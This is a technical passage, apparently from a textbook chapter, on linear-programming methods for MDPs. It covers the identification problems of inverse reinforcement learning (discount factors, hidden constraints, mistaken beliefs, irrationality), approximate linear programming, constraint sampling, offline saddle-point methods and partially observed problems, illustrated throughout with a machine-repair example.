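A patient operator with γ = 0.9 and a repair cost of c = 1.5 acts the same as an impatient one with γ = 0.3 and c = 0.3. The average of these two explanations, γ = 0.6 and c = 0.9, does not explain this behavior, because at γ = 0.6 repair is worthwhile only up to a cost of 0.857. The feasible set is therefore no longer convex, and a solver that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum.

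In practice, an analyst can choose a grid of discount factors and solve one linear program for each. In the example, each program returns the largest feasible c, and these values give the curve in the table. An analyst who works with occupancy measures must recompute d at every grid point, since d depends on γ. The operator's share of time on Worn machines is 0.2 at γ = 0.5 but 0.31 at γ = 0.9.

The γ with the largest margin is a poor guide to the true discount factor. If costs cannot be negative, the largest-margin rule sets c to zero, and the two Bellman slacks then sum to (1 + γ)/(1 + γ/2). This sum increases with γ, so the rule selects the highest discount factor on the grid, whatever the true one is.

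*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two-level method to several experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For five experts, a grid search over 20 discount factors each would require solving 3.2 million linear programs. The paper therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of the programs already solved and uses it to choose the next discount factors to try.

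They also found that adding up the experts' margins can assign the same discount factor to experts who behave differently. Both policies would then have to be optimal in the same problem, so the solution treats a real difference in patience as indifference between the policies. Their version first uses a linear program to find where each expert's action can be strictly better than the alternatives, then maximises the smallest margin at those points.

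The two-environment result of Cao and colleagues can also apply to two experts with different discount factors, but only if the analyst knows those factors. Yao and colleagues prove that if experts receive an entropy bonus and the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the experts' policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be wrong. The second case is more dangerous because a unique answer looks trustworthy. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward, so additional experts can help expose a wrong assumption.

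### Variables that affect only the future

Economists estimate similar models under the name dynamic discrete choice, usually with agents whose choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that influences them. Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, without further restrictions, for any discount factor some set of rewards fits the choices exactly. Researchers therefore often assume a discount factor, such as 0.95.

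Others look for a variable that changes what the agent can expect later but not what it receives now. For example, the expected resale price of a textbook doesn't affect how useful the book is this term, so if students respond strongly to it, they must care about the future. Abbring and Daljord show that each such exclusion restriction gives one equation in which the discount factor γ is the only unknown. But γ enters the equation through a matrix inverse, so there can be several solutions. Leaving aside values close to 1, the restriction narrows γ to a finite set. This set contains a single value in some important cases, such as renewal problems, where an action like replacing a part resets the process.

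These results use the exact odds of each choice. An operator who never randomises reveals less, and the observer then has to choose the variable carefully. For a wear probability q, the condition for repair can be written as

1/γ − 1/c ≤ 1 − q.

The left side is 1/3 both for an operator with γ = 0.5 and c = 0.6 and for one with γ = 0.9 and c = 1.286. They behave identically at every rate of wear, so no experiment that changes only q can distinguish them, but one that adds a delay can. If a repaired machine spends an extra period in the workshop, the highest acceptable cost at q = 0.5 becomes 2γ²/(2 − γ). This is 0.333 for the impatient operator, who stops repairing, and 1.473 for the patient one, who continues.

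All of this assumes a constant discount factor. A present-biased agent discounts the step from now to the next period more heavily than later steps, so its discounting takes two parameters to describe. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions. Some preferences don't fit any fixed γ. In an example from *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns plausible utilities to several routes. A three-state MDP that fits the agent's best choices then ranks the low and middle paths in the wrong order, whatever the discount factor.

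### Hidden constraints

An agent may also leave a rewarding action alone because something prevents it from taking that action. If the observer knows the reward, this inverse problem is linear. As we saw for constrained MDPs, a limit on the average of k(s,a) works like a charge of λk(s,a) on each action, where λ is the shadow price. The observer can treat the whole charge, w(s,a) = λk(s,a), as one non-negative unknown and look for w and v such that

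v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − w(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

with equality for the actions the agent takes. Any solution gives a valid constraint, namely that the average of w must not exceed its average under the observed behaviour. The observer cannot learn k and λ separately, because doubling k and halving λ leaves the charge unchanged.

Suppose an observer knows that c = 0.6 and γ = 0.5 and sees an operator who never repairs. We found with policy iteration that repairing a Worn machine would gain this operator 0.067, so the charge on that repair must be at least 0.067. The operator would not repair a Good machine even if it were allowed, so the observer cannot tell whether a rule forbids that too.

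Constraints can explain too much, because a ban on every action the agent does not take accounts for any deterministic policy. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the smallest set of restrictions that explains the behaviour. An unused action that would have earned more reward must have a higher expected cost than the expert's own action, but other unused actions need not. This still leaves a set of possible cost functions. Their analysis covers limits that allow no cost at all and, for looser limits, only deterministic experts. That excludes many policies that are optimal under a limit, such as that of the operator who repairs with probability 0.375 because of a cap on repairs.

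Yue and colleagues also bound the error in the recovered costs by the errors in the estimated transitions and in the estimated gains from unused actions. The bound is weak when one of these gains is small, and in the machine example the gain from repairing is only 0.067. An observer who put the wear probability at 0.7 instead of 0.5 would calculate a loss of 0.012 from repairing and conclude that the operator was under no constraint.

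Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider the opposite case, where the observer knows the constraints but not the reward. They prove that if the agent's objective includes a strictly convex smoothing term, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with reward r − w. An observer who ignores the constraints will therefore recover r − w, which fits the behaviour perfectly but may not carry over to new conditions.

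The operator with the cap on repairs has no smoothing term, but the same problem arises. An observer who ignores the cap infers a repair cost of 2/3 instead of 0.6. If the wear probability rises to 0.6, repair is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.625. The observer then predicts that the operator will stop repairing, but the operator keeps repairing as much as the cap allows.

If the observer knows neither the reward nor the constraints, the agent's behaviour provides information only about r − w. To separate r from w, the observer has to see the agent act when the limit does not bind. For example, if the firm triples its repair crew, an operator with a cost of 0.6 will repair every Worn machine, whereas one with a cost of 2/3 will still be indifferent.

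### Mistaken beliefs about the dynamics

The agent plans using the transition probabilities it believes in, which may be wrong. Economists usually rule out wrong beliefs by assuming rational expectations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong assumption, but it lets the observer estimate the agent's beliefs from recorded transitions.

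Without this assumption, the observer needs to find believed probabilities P̂(s′|s,a) and values v that make the policy optimal. Ghatrani and Ghate study this problem for known rewards. Given the values, a linear program can find transition probabilities and a policy that achieve them. Given the policy instead, the problem is bilinear because the unknown probabilities are multiplied by the unknown values. Of the methods they tested on random MDPs, sequential linear programming performed best. It replaces these products with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the resulting program and repeats. It was faster than an exact method, but as a heuristic it can miss the best solution.

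Even with known rewards, several beliefs can explain the same policy. At c = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, never repairing is optimal for an operator who believes that a Good machine wears out with probability 2/3 or more. It is also optimal for one who has the right wear probability but believes that at most 90% of repairs succeed. The observer therefore needs to limit which beliefs to consider. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers inferred what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chances. The researchers could assume that winning the game was worth 1 and losing it 0, and they also restricted the form of the beliefs.

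When the reward is also unknown, a high reward and an over-optimistic belief can lead to the same behavior. An operator who repairs at a cost of 0.8 is making a mistake if machines wear out with probability 0.5, but not if the probability is 0.25 or less. An observer who assumes the operator's beliefs are correct would therefore infer a cost of 0.667 or below.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and beliefs together. They maximise the average over the recorded steps of

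log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s,a),

where π is the best policy for the estimated reward and beliefs, with an entropy bonus, and λ here measures the analyst's confidence that the expert understands the environment. A large λ keeps the beliefs close to the recorded transitions. Where there are no records, the method assumes dynamics that are unfavourable to the learned policy, which makes that policy cautious. In simulated robot-control tasks it outperformed the leading methods for fixed datasets. This is evidence that the policies were good, but not that the estimated beliefs were those of the expert. Wei and colleagues themselves say that the prior only reduces the ambiguity "to some extent".

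An expert's competence can also help an observer estimate transition probabilities. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues assume that the expert is nearly optimal and use this to estimate transitions that the data cover poorly. They tested the method on the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care. Similarly, an observer who had never seen a machine wear out but knew that c = 0.6 and γ = 0.5 could infer from the operator's repairs that the wear probability was at most 2/3.

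### Several unknowns at once

Many explanations could account for the operator never making repairs. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others at their true values.

| Unknown | Explanation for never repairing |
|---|---|
| Repair cost | c is at least 0.667 |
| Discount factor | γ is at most 0.462 |
| Constraint | repairing a Worn machine carries a hidden charge of at least 0.067 |
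| Belief about wear | the operator thinks q is at least 0.667 |
| Belief about repairs | the operator thinks that at most 90% of them succeed |
| Rationality | the operator is making a mistake that costs 0.013 in total reward |

Counting the unknowns suggests the same thing. A randomised policy for the machine consists of two numbers, but even if we fix one reward in each state, we still have to find two rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust make a similar count for MDPs of any size.

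*Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dong and Wang, 2024) puts several unknowns into one program. These can include rewards, transition probabilities, and actions or states known only to be on a list of candidates, such as the position of a blocked square on a grid. The program also allows for mistakes by selecting the deterministic policy closest to the observed one that is optimal for some values of the unknowns. Binary variables mark the chosen action in each state, which makes the problem non-convex. The paper's heuristic assumes a limit on the number of states with a wrong action and searches the possible sets of such states. With 100 states and three errors, there are 161,700 sets.

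A more flexible program does not remove the ambiguity. If the reward is free, a reward of zero makes the observed policy optimal without changing any action, and a penalty on large rewards favours this answer even more. Unrestricted rewards and transitions can fit almost anything, so useful results come from what the analyst already knows. For example, a list of five candidate squares can be enough to locate an obstacle.

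### Separating goals from errors

The last row of the table raises a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

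Every reward function provably belongs to some planner-reward pair that is compatible with the observed policy π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π is compatible with any reward function. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily remove this ambiguity, although it can help with the ambiguities of ordinary IRL. If an assistant then tries to serve the person, it will lose at least half as much as the worst policy could under some reward function that is still possible.

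The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this favours the wrong answers. Take any sensible pair. A short additional program can apply the planner to the reward, obtain π, and build one of these instead:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero;
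- a planner that maximises only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for the rest;
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

These pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest compatible pair. The true pair is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with examples but leave it as a conjecture. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest description.

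Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length to their description. The operator who runs Good machines and repairs Worn ones could be maximising profit, or trying to minimise it and failing completely. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would repair Good machines forever and produce nothing.

The theorem shows that inference needs some assumption about rationality, but the assumption can be fairly weak. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who make mistakes at first and then improve. It first assumes only that the person's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by copying the person's last action in each state, with a total extra loss of at most the number of states.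 But the observer cannot recover the sizes of the rewards, because someone who quickly settles on the better of two actions may behave the same way whether the other is slightly worse or much worse.

The observer can also recover the sizes under the stronger assumption that the person chooses better actions with higher probability according to a known formula, and that their estimates converge to the truth. In the one-state case, the observer must also know the sum of the rewards.

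Pitis responds to the impossibility result with axioms for rational planning. One requires an agent to rank its plans in the same order before and after it takes an action, which present-biased people often fail to do.

The linear program for recovering rewards makes the following assumptions:

- The agent maximises its expected total reward, or falls short by no more than a declared amount.
- It discounts at a constant rate that the analyst knows.
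- It believes the transition probabilities in the program.
- It can take every listed action, subject only to the stated limits.
- It sees the same state as the observer.

The first assumption is enough to rule out the profit-minimising operator. If the signs of the true rewards are reversed, running Good machines and repairing Worn ones falls 0.68 short of the best total, so any allowance below 0.68 excludes this explanation. The zero reward still satisfies the assumption, so the program also needs a selection rule.

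The analyst cannot tell from the behaviour alone how much of it is error, and must choose the allowance on other grounds. An allowance also limits only how much worse than optimal the agent's errors make its behaviour, not the direction of those errors, and human errors are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If an operator consistently neglects repairs out of habit, a program with a small allowance will return an objective in which repairs are expensive, and more records of the same behaviour will not correct it.

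## Large and continuous state spaces

The exact programs grow with the number of states, and that number grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Suppose one repair crew looks after n machines like the one in our example, each Good or Worn. In each period the crew repairs at most one machine, and the rest run. There are then 2ⁿ states and n + 1 actions.

| Machines | States | State-action pairs |
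|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,264 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 22 million |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 33 billion |

The occupancy program has one variable for each state-action pair and one constraint for each state, and the value program has the reverse. GPU solvers can handle larger programs, but each extra machine still more than doubles the program's size. A continuous quantity such as temperature gives infinitely many states.

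### Approximate linear programming

In 2003 Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy analysed a way to shrink the value program. The analyst chooses K basis functions f₁, …, f_K and considers only values of the form

v(s) = θ₁ f₁(s) + … + θ_K f_K(s).

The unknowns are now the K weights θ, but the objective and the inequalities stay the same. Every feasible v is still at least v⋆ in every state, so minimising the objective finds the feasible combination closest to v⋆, with the error in each state weighted by μ(s).

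The crudest choice is a single constant function, which gives every state the same value θ. For one machine, the inequality for running it when it is Good becomes θ ≥ 1 + 0.5θ, and the other three inequalities are weaker. The smallest θ that satisfies all four is 2, which gives an objective of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, while the true optimum is 0.68.

The dual shows where the extra 0.32 comes from. There is now one dual constraint for each basis function instead of one for each state:

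Σₛ fᵢ(s) [mass leaving s − starting mass − discounted mass arriving] = 0.

Restricting the values therefore loosens the flow constraints. With the constant function, the only remaining requirement is that the masses add up to 1, so the program puts all the mass on running a Good machine, as if it never wore out.

Better basis functions can bring the result close to the true optimum. For the 30 machines, with a constant and the number of Good machines as basis functions, the two-weight program returns a value of 0.133 plus 1.333 for each Good machine, or 40.133 if all of them start Good. The true optimum is about 40.067. Without repairs each machine is worth 4/3, and from the second period onwards the crew can gain 0.067 per period by repairing a Worn one. The loosened flow constraints track only the average number of Good machines, so the program's value also includes the gain from a repair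 in the first period, when no machine is Worn.

De Farias and Van Roy bounded the error when the basis functions include a constant. Suppose some combination of them is within ε of v⋆ in every state. Applying the Bellman equation once gives values within γε of v⋆, so the combination violates each inequality by at most (1 + γ)ε. Adding a constant k to every value increases every slack by (1 − γ)k, so k = (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) makes the combination feasible. It is then within ε + k = 2ε/(1 − γ) of v⋆. The program's solution has a μ-weighted average error no larger than this.

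The factor 2/(1 − γ) is 4 for the machine, where γ = 0.5, but rises to 200 at γ = 0.99. The bound also depends on the state where the approximation fits worst, so one rare state that the basis functions fit badly can make the bound too loose to be useful. When a constant approximates the machine's value function, ε is 0.64 and the bound is 2.56, while the actual error in Good is 0.64.

### Choosing the state weights

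In the exact program, any positive state weights give the same v⋆. In the approximate one, they determine where the errors fall. With two machines and the same two basis functions, the values are:

| | Both Worn | One Good | Both Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.119 | 1.438 | 2.714 |
| All weight on "both Good" | 0.160 | 1.440 | 2.720 |
| All weight on "both Worn" | 0.133 | 1.467 | 2.800 |

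The best weights depend on which states the resulting policy visits. If the agent follows the policy that looks best under a feasible v, its loss of total reward is at most the average of v(s) − v⋆(s), weighted by the share of time that policy spends in each state. The analyst doesn't know those shares before solving the program. One can solve it, simulate the resulting policy, use its state frequencies as the new weights and solve again, but this procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

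### Sampling the constraints

The approximate program still has an inequality for each state-action pair. A simple remedy is to keep a random sample of them. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* quotes a general result for convex programs with K unknowns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the solution violates at most a share ε of all the constraints if the sample size is at least

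(2/ε) log(1/δ) + 2K + (2K/ε) log(2/ε).

The share is measured under the distribution used for sampling. With ε = δ = 0.01, two weights require about 3,000 sampled constraints, and 50 weights require about 54,000. The formula does not include the total number of constraints, so about 3,000 of the 33 billion are enough for the 30 machines.

However, the guarantee concerns how many constraints the solution violates, and even one violation can greatly change the result. In the one-machine problem with a constant value, leaving out the inequality for running a Good machine changes the answer from 1.0 to 0, which is no longer an upper bound on v⋆. Guarantees about the quality of the values or the policy need a sampling distribution that covers the important states. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, Fathi and Lee (2026) criticize two 2012 extensions for relying on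 knowledge of how often an optimal policy visits each state.

### Factored models and aggregation

A factored MDP describes the state by several variables, and the next value of each depends on only a few of the current variables. The reward is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables. This description can be short even when there are many states, and it can make sampling unnecessary.

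If each basis function involves few variables, every inequality says that a sum of small terms must not exceed zero. It is enough to require this of the largest sum, and a solver can find the largest sum by eliminating one variable at a time. Suppose 30 machines stand in a line and each term g₁, …, g₂₉ involves two neighbours. For a given action, introduce unknowns u₁(x₂) with

u₁(x₂) ≥ g₁(x₁,x₂) for all four combinations of x₁ and x₂,

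then u₂(x₃) ≥ u₁(x₂) + g₂(x₂,x₃), and so on down the line. This replaces a billion inequalities with 118. The saving disappears if the terms are so interconnected that eliminating one variable creates a term involving most of the others. A short description doesn't guarantee simple values either. The shared crew already makes the exact values of the two machines slightly different from a sum of separate terms.

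Aggregation merges states that are similar enough to share a value. It is the special case in which each basis function is 1 on one group of states and 0 elsewhere, so the flow constraints hold only for each group as a whole. Merging Good and Worn gives the constant function, which has an error of 0.32. Merging is exact in other cases. For example, if the 30 machines are identical, only the number of Good ones matters, so 31 states are enough to replace the original set of about a billion.

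*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* transforms occupancy measures instead of merging states. A matrix T maps the state-action masses of the original problem to those of a new one, and a matrix W does the same for the state masses. Summing the transformed state-action masses over the actions in a state must give that state's transformed mass, and the next-state flows must also match. The new problem has as many states and actions as the original, but it may have a more convenient structure.

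In the paper's four-state example, the process starts in the first state and eventually moves either to the second, where it stays forever, or to the third or fourth, after which it moves only between those two. The transformation moves half of the first state's mass to the third, which splits the problem into two independent ones. Their optimal totals, 0.44 and 0.27, add up to the original 0.71. In general, the transformed problem can have a higher optimum than the original, because some of its occupancy measures map back to negative masses. The solution here does not, so the split is valid. The paper uses hand-picked matrices and leaves the search for useful ones to future work, so it has not shown that the method helps with large problems.

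### Learned basis functions and log barriers

Most applications fix the basis functions in advance, and the program can't improve them if they fit badly. Fathi and Lee build new ones from the model. They solve the approximate program, substitute its solution v into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and add the result, Tv, as a basis function. As in the exact value program, Tv is feasible and at least as close to v⋆ as v is. The next solution therefore improves the objective by at least the weighted average of v − Tv. In the machine example, the constant solution v = 2 gives Tv = 2 for Good and 1 for Worn. Linear combinations of Tv and the constant function can represent any pair of values, so the second program is exact.

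Fathi and Lee prove that the method converges to v⋆ for any positive state weights, whereas a recent method that draws basis functions at random may need more basis functions than there are states. But calculating Tv in every state takes as much work as a step of value iteration, so the exact version suits problems where value iteration is also an option. For larger problems, they use a sample of the constraints. Each new function is still certified to improve the result on the sample, but the proof of convergence to v⋆ no longer applies. In tests on perishable stock and queues, their methods significantly outperformed existing ones.

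Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, address a different difficulty, that inequalities are awkward for the gradient methods used to train neural networks. They replace the inequalities with a penalty that becomes infinite as a slack approaches zero. With state values, the problem becomes

minimise (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) − η Σ log z(s,a),

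where z is the Bellman slack and η > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. Setting the derivatives to zero gives exactly the flow constraints, with d(s,a) = η/z(s,a). Since each product d(s,a) z(s,a) equals η, the gap between the value objective and the total reward of d is η times the number of pairs.

For the machine with η = 0.01, the objective is 0.706 and the total reward of d is 0.666, so the gap is 0.04. The policy read from d repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.54. The greedy policy under the barrier's values always repairs it, which is optimal.

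Lee and colleagues use action values, one for each state-action pair, instead of state values. They prove upper and lower bounds on the error that are proportional to η, and show that gradient descent converges exponentially fast when a table stores every value. Their neural-network version performed about as well as the deep Q-network, a standard method for learning action values, and much better on some tasks. The proofs for tables don't cover these networks, and Lee and colleagues call this part of the evaluation preliminary.

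### Saddle points and density ratios

The methods so far need the transition probabilities, at least for sampled pairs. Another family needs only recorded transitions. It starts from a function that combines the two linear programs:

L(d,v) = (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) + Σ d(s,a) [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s)].

Maximising over non-negative d and minimising over v leads to a saddle point, where changing d alone cannot increase the objective and changing v alone cannot decrease it. At this point, d solves the occupancy program and v solves the value program.

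Let d_D(s,a) be the frequency of the pair (s,a) in the data, and write d(s,a) = w(s,a) d_D(s,a). The unknown w is a density ratio, like the one in the offline inverse program. The second sum in L becomes the average of w(s,a)[r(s,a) + γ v(s′) − v(s)] over the recorded transitions, so the transition probabilities no longer appear. In large problems, neural networks or other restricted families of functions represent w and v.

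The data must include the state-action pairs that a good policy visits. Suppose the data come from the operator who repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.375. The optimal policy runs a Good machine 1.09 times as often as this operator does and repairs a Worn one twice as often, so the largest ratio, C, is 2. If the data come from an operator who never repairs, C is infinite and the method cannot evaluate repairs.

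In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) identify two further problems. The first is that a policy is hard to recover from w, because π(a|s) is proportional to w(s,a) d_D(s,a) and d_D is unknown. Existing methods imitate the recorded actions, weighted by w. Ko and colleagues construct an example with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which this imitation picks the wrong policy with constant probability, even though it would pick the right one with unlimited data. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids this step by making the policy an explicit unknown.

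The second problem is that restricted families can create false saddle points. A limited family of value functions cannot penalise every violation of the flow constraints, which is why the constant function gave 1.0 for the machine. Ko and colleagues prove that a false saddle point can exist even if the families contain an optimal policy, its occupancy measure and the relevant optimal action values. They rule it out by assuming that the family also contains the action values of every candidate policy, which they acknowledge is a strong condition. They also assume that some policy satisfies every side constraint by some margin. Under these assumptions, the loss of reward and the constraint violations are of order C/√n for n recorded transitions, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sizes of the families.

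They tested PDOCRL on eight simulated robot-control tasks with a limit on costs. It was the only one of eight methods to stay within the limit on every task, and its costs averaged 30% of the limit. But its average normalised reward of 0.30 was the lowest of the eight. Imitating only the safe trajectories gave an average reward of 0.52, with costs averaging 82% of the limit. A version of PDOCRL that extracted the policy from w had an average reward of −0.22 and costs at almost twice the limit. The results support making the policy an explicit unknown, but they also show that PDOCRL often stays within the cost limit by achieving little on the task.

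### Approximating the feasible reward set

In the inverse task, restricting the values can shrink the set of rewards that pass the feasibility test, while sampling the constraints can enlarge it. A reward r is feasible if some v gives a zero duality gap and no negative slack. If the analyst considers only values built from basis functions, every reward that passes is still feasible, because the v that the solver found meets both conditions. But a feasible reward fails the test if every v that meets them lies outside the chosen family, so the result is an inner approximation of the feasible reward set.

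Sampling drops some of the inequalities, so it gives an outer approximation that contains every feasible reward and some infeasible ones. An analyst who does both can get a set that includes some infeasible rewards and excludes some feasible ones.

The operator runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one. If only the repair cost c is unknown, its feasible values go up to 2/3.

- With a constant value θ, both demonstrated actions must have zero slack, so both must earn 0.5θ. Running a Good machine earns 1, so repairing a Worn one must also earn 1. The only cost that passes is −1.
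- With unrestricted values but no inequality for running a Worn machine, every cost up to 4 passes.

Restricting the values excludes the true cost of 0.6, and dropping one inequality makes the bound six times too high. In large problems, restricted values often make a gap of exactly zero impossible, so practical methods minimise the violation instead.

### Continuous states and actions

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds* does this for continuous states and actions. It represents the unknown cost function by n_c basis functions and the values by n_v, with a limit on the size of the weights. The program then minimises ε subject to three conditions:

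- the demonstrator's average slack is at most ε;
- every slack is at least −ε;
- the integral of the slack over all states and actions is 1.

The last condition excludes constant costs and fixes the scale. If the minimum is ε, the demonstrator's unscaled value is within (2 − γ)ε/(1 − γ) of optimal under the recovered cost. This bound is 3ε at γ = 0.5 and 101ε at γ = 0.99. A large minimum indicates that the basis functions cannot explain the behaviour.

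There are infinitely many slacks, so the method checks only a sample. It assumes that the states and actions fill a bounded region and that the costs and transitions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or action changes the cost and the expected future value by at most a proportional amount. An inequality that holds at one point therefore nearly holds at nearby points. If the sample is large enough, then with probability 1 − δ the extra violation at any point is at most a chosen tolerance.

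The sample size comes from the formula for constraint sampling, with n_c + n_v + 1 unknowns. But the permitted share of violated constraints must be as small as the chance of sampling a point within a short distance of any given point. In a space of D dimensions, counting both state and action variables, that chance shrinks in proportion to the distance raised to the power D. Reducing the tolerance tenfold divides the permitted share by 100 in two dimensions and by a million in six. With 13 unknowns and δ = 0.05, reducing the permitted share from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the sample size from about 14,000 to 2.6 million.

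The paper suggests sampling from the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which might scale better. But if the demonstrator is deterministic, this would omit the inequality for every action it doesn't take, and the same omission made a wrong reward feasible in the offline program. Sampling from a mixture that also includes alternative actions in the states the demonstrator visits would avoid this.

If the transitions are unknown, the method also needs a simulator that can generate next states for any chosen state-action pair. The only test problem had one state variable and one action variable, with a quadratic cost and γ = 0.99. Over 1,000 repetitions, the recovered cost met the tolerance more often with larger samples, and the method needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. The test doesn't show whether this gap persists in higher dimensions.

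### Noisy measurements

Sensors rarely record a continuous state exactly, and fitting the optimality conditions directly to noisy data gives inconsistent estimates, which don't converge to the true values as more data is collected. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) corrects for the noise before solving the inverse program. The method approximates the slack by a polynomial, so its average under the demonstrator's occupancy measure depends only on moments such as the averages of x, x² and xa for state x and action a. If the noise distribution is known, so is its effect on each moment. For example, independent noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average of x² by 0.01. The method also uses the known dynamics, which link the moments of successive states, to improve the estimates.

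The inverse program then minimises the average slack, subject to the slack being non-negative everywhere. Wang and colleagues enforce this condition by writing the slack as a weighted sum of squares, which cannot be negative, rather than by checking it at sampled points. The problem remains convex. The analyst must know the transitions, the discount factor, the noise distribution and the functions that make up the cost, so that only the coefficients of those functions are unknown. The records must also be long enough to cover every state that matters under the demonstrator's policy.

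In a linear system with two state variables, the method recovered the coefficients from 256 short trajectories, with typical errors of about 0.01 when the coefficient vector was scaled to length 1. In a nonlinear temperature-control problem, the mean error fell to about 0.02 with 512 trajectories at all three noise levels tested. It then stopped falling because the polynomial approximation had become the main source of error. Using higher-degree polynomials reduced the error further.

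Wang and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's average slack tends to zero as the number of trajectories and the polynomial degrees grow. This alone doesn't establish their conclusion that the estimated cost converges to the true one, because several costs can have zero slack for the same behaviour. They recovered the true cost in their tests because it had only two or three unknown coefficients, multiplying known functions.

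## Partially observed problems

So far the agent has been able to see the state, but in many problems it can't. A doctor sees symptoms instead of the disease, and a robot sees only what is within range of its sensors. Karl Johan Åström described such problems in 1965. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) adds two items to the six that define an MDP: a set of observations z, and the probability O(z|s) of each observation in each state. The agent has to choose its actions based on what it observes.

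Under partial observability, the flow constraints still hold but are no longer sufficient, because some occupancy measures that satisfy them can be produced only by an agent that sees the state.

### A program over beliefs

One solution is to replace the state with a belief, the probability b(s) of each state given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

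b′(s′) = O(z|s′) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / N,

where N is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the machine has a gauge that shows its condition correctly 90% of the time. After the operator runs a Good machine once, it is Worn with probability 0.5. A reading of "Worn" raises this to 0.9, and a reading of "Good" lowers it to 0.1.

The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future, so the POMDP is an ordinary MDP with beliefs as its states. The reward for taking action a in belief b is the average of r(s,a) over the belief, Σ b(s) r(s,a). The occupancy program has the same form as before, with variables d(b,a) and one flow constraint per belief.

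The difficulty is the number of beliefs. Suppose the operator has no gauge and doesn't see the machine's earnings, which would reveal its condition. After n runs since the last repair, the operator believes the machine is Worn with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Every n gives a different belief, so even this problem has infinitely many variables and constraints.

This problem is simple enough to solve by hand. An operator who cannot see the machine but can count periods does best by running it for five periods, repairing it in the sixth and starting again. This policy earns a total reward of 0.6674, compared with 0.6667 for never repairing and 0.68 for an operator who can see the machine.

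In general there is no such shortcut. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, cite the main hardness results:

- With a finite horizon, finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.
- With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case exactly.

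Discounting allows an approximation that ignores distant steps, but the number of possible histories still grows exponentially with the number of steps kept.

A compromise is to remember only the last few steps. Kara (2025), in *Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory*, computes beliefs from the last N actions and the observations around them, as if the belief before that had always been the same. The resulting error in the optimal value is at most

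(largest cost)/(1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ Lₜ,

where Lₜ is the expected distance between the exact belief and the approximate one. This is small if the process soon forgets where it began. For the blind operator, two beliefs that start far apart differ by at most 0.5ᴺ after N runs, and a window of five actions is enough for the optimal policy: repair if all five were runs. But long windows are expensive. With 10 observations and four actions, a window of five actions and six observations already has about a billion possible contents.

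### Memoryless policies

A cheaper solution is to let the action depend only on the current observation. Such a policy consists of probabilities π(a|z), and it must behave the same way in states that look the same. For the machine without a gauge, this means that the probability of running it must be equal in both states:

d(Good,run)/d(Good) = d(Worn,run)/d(Worn).

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term gives

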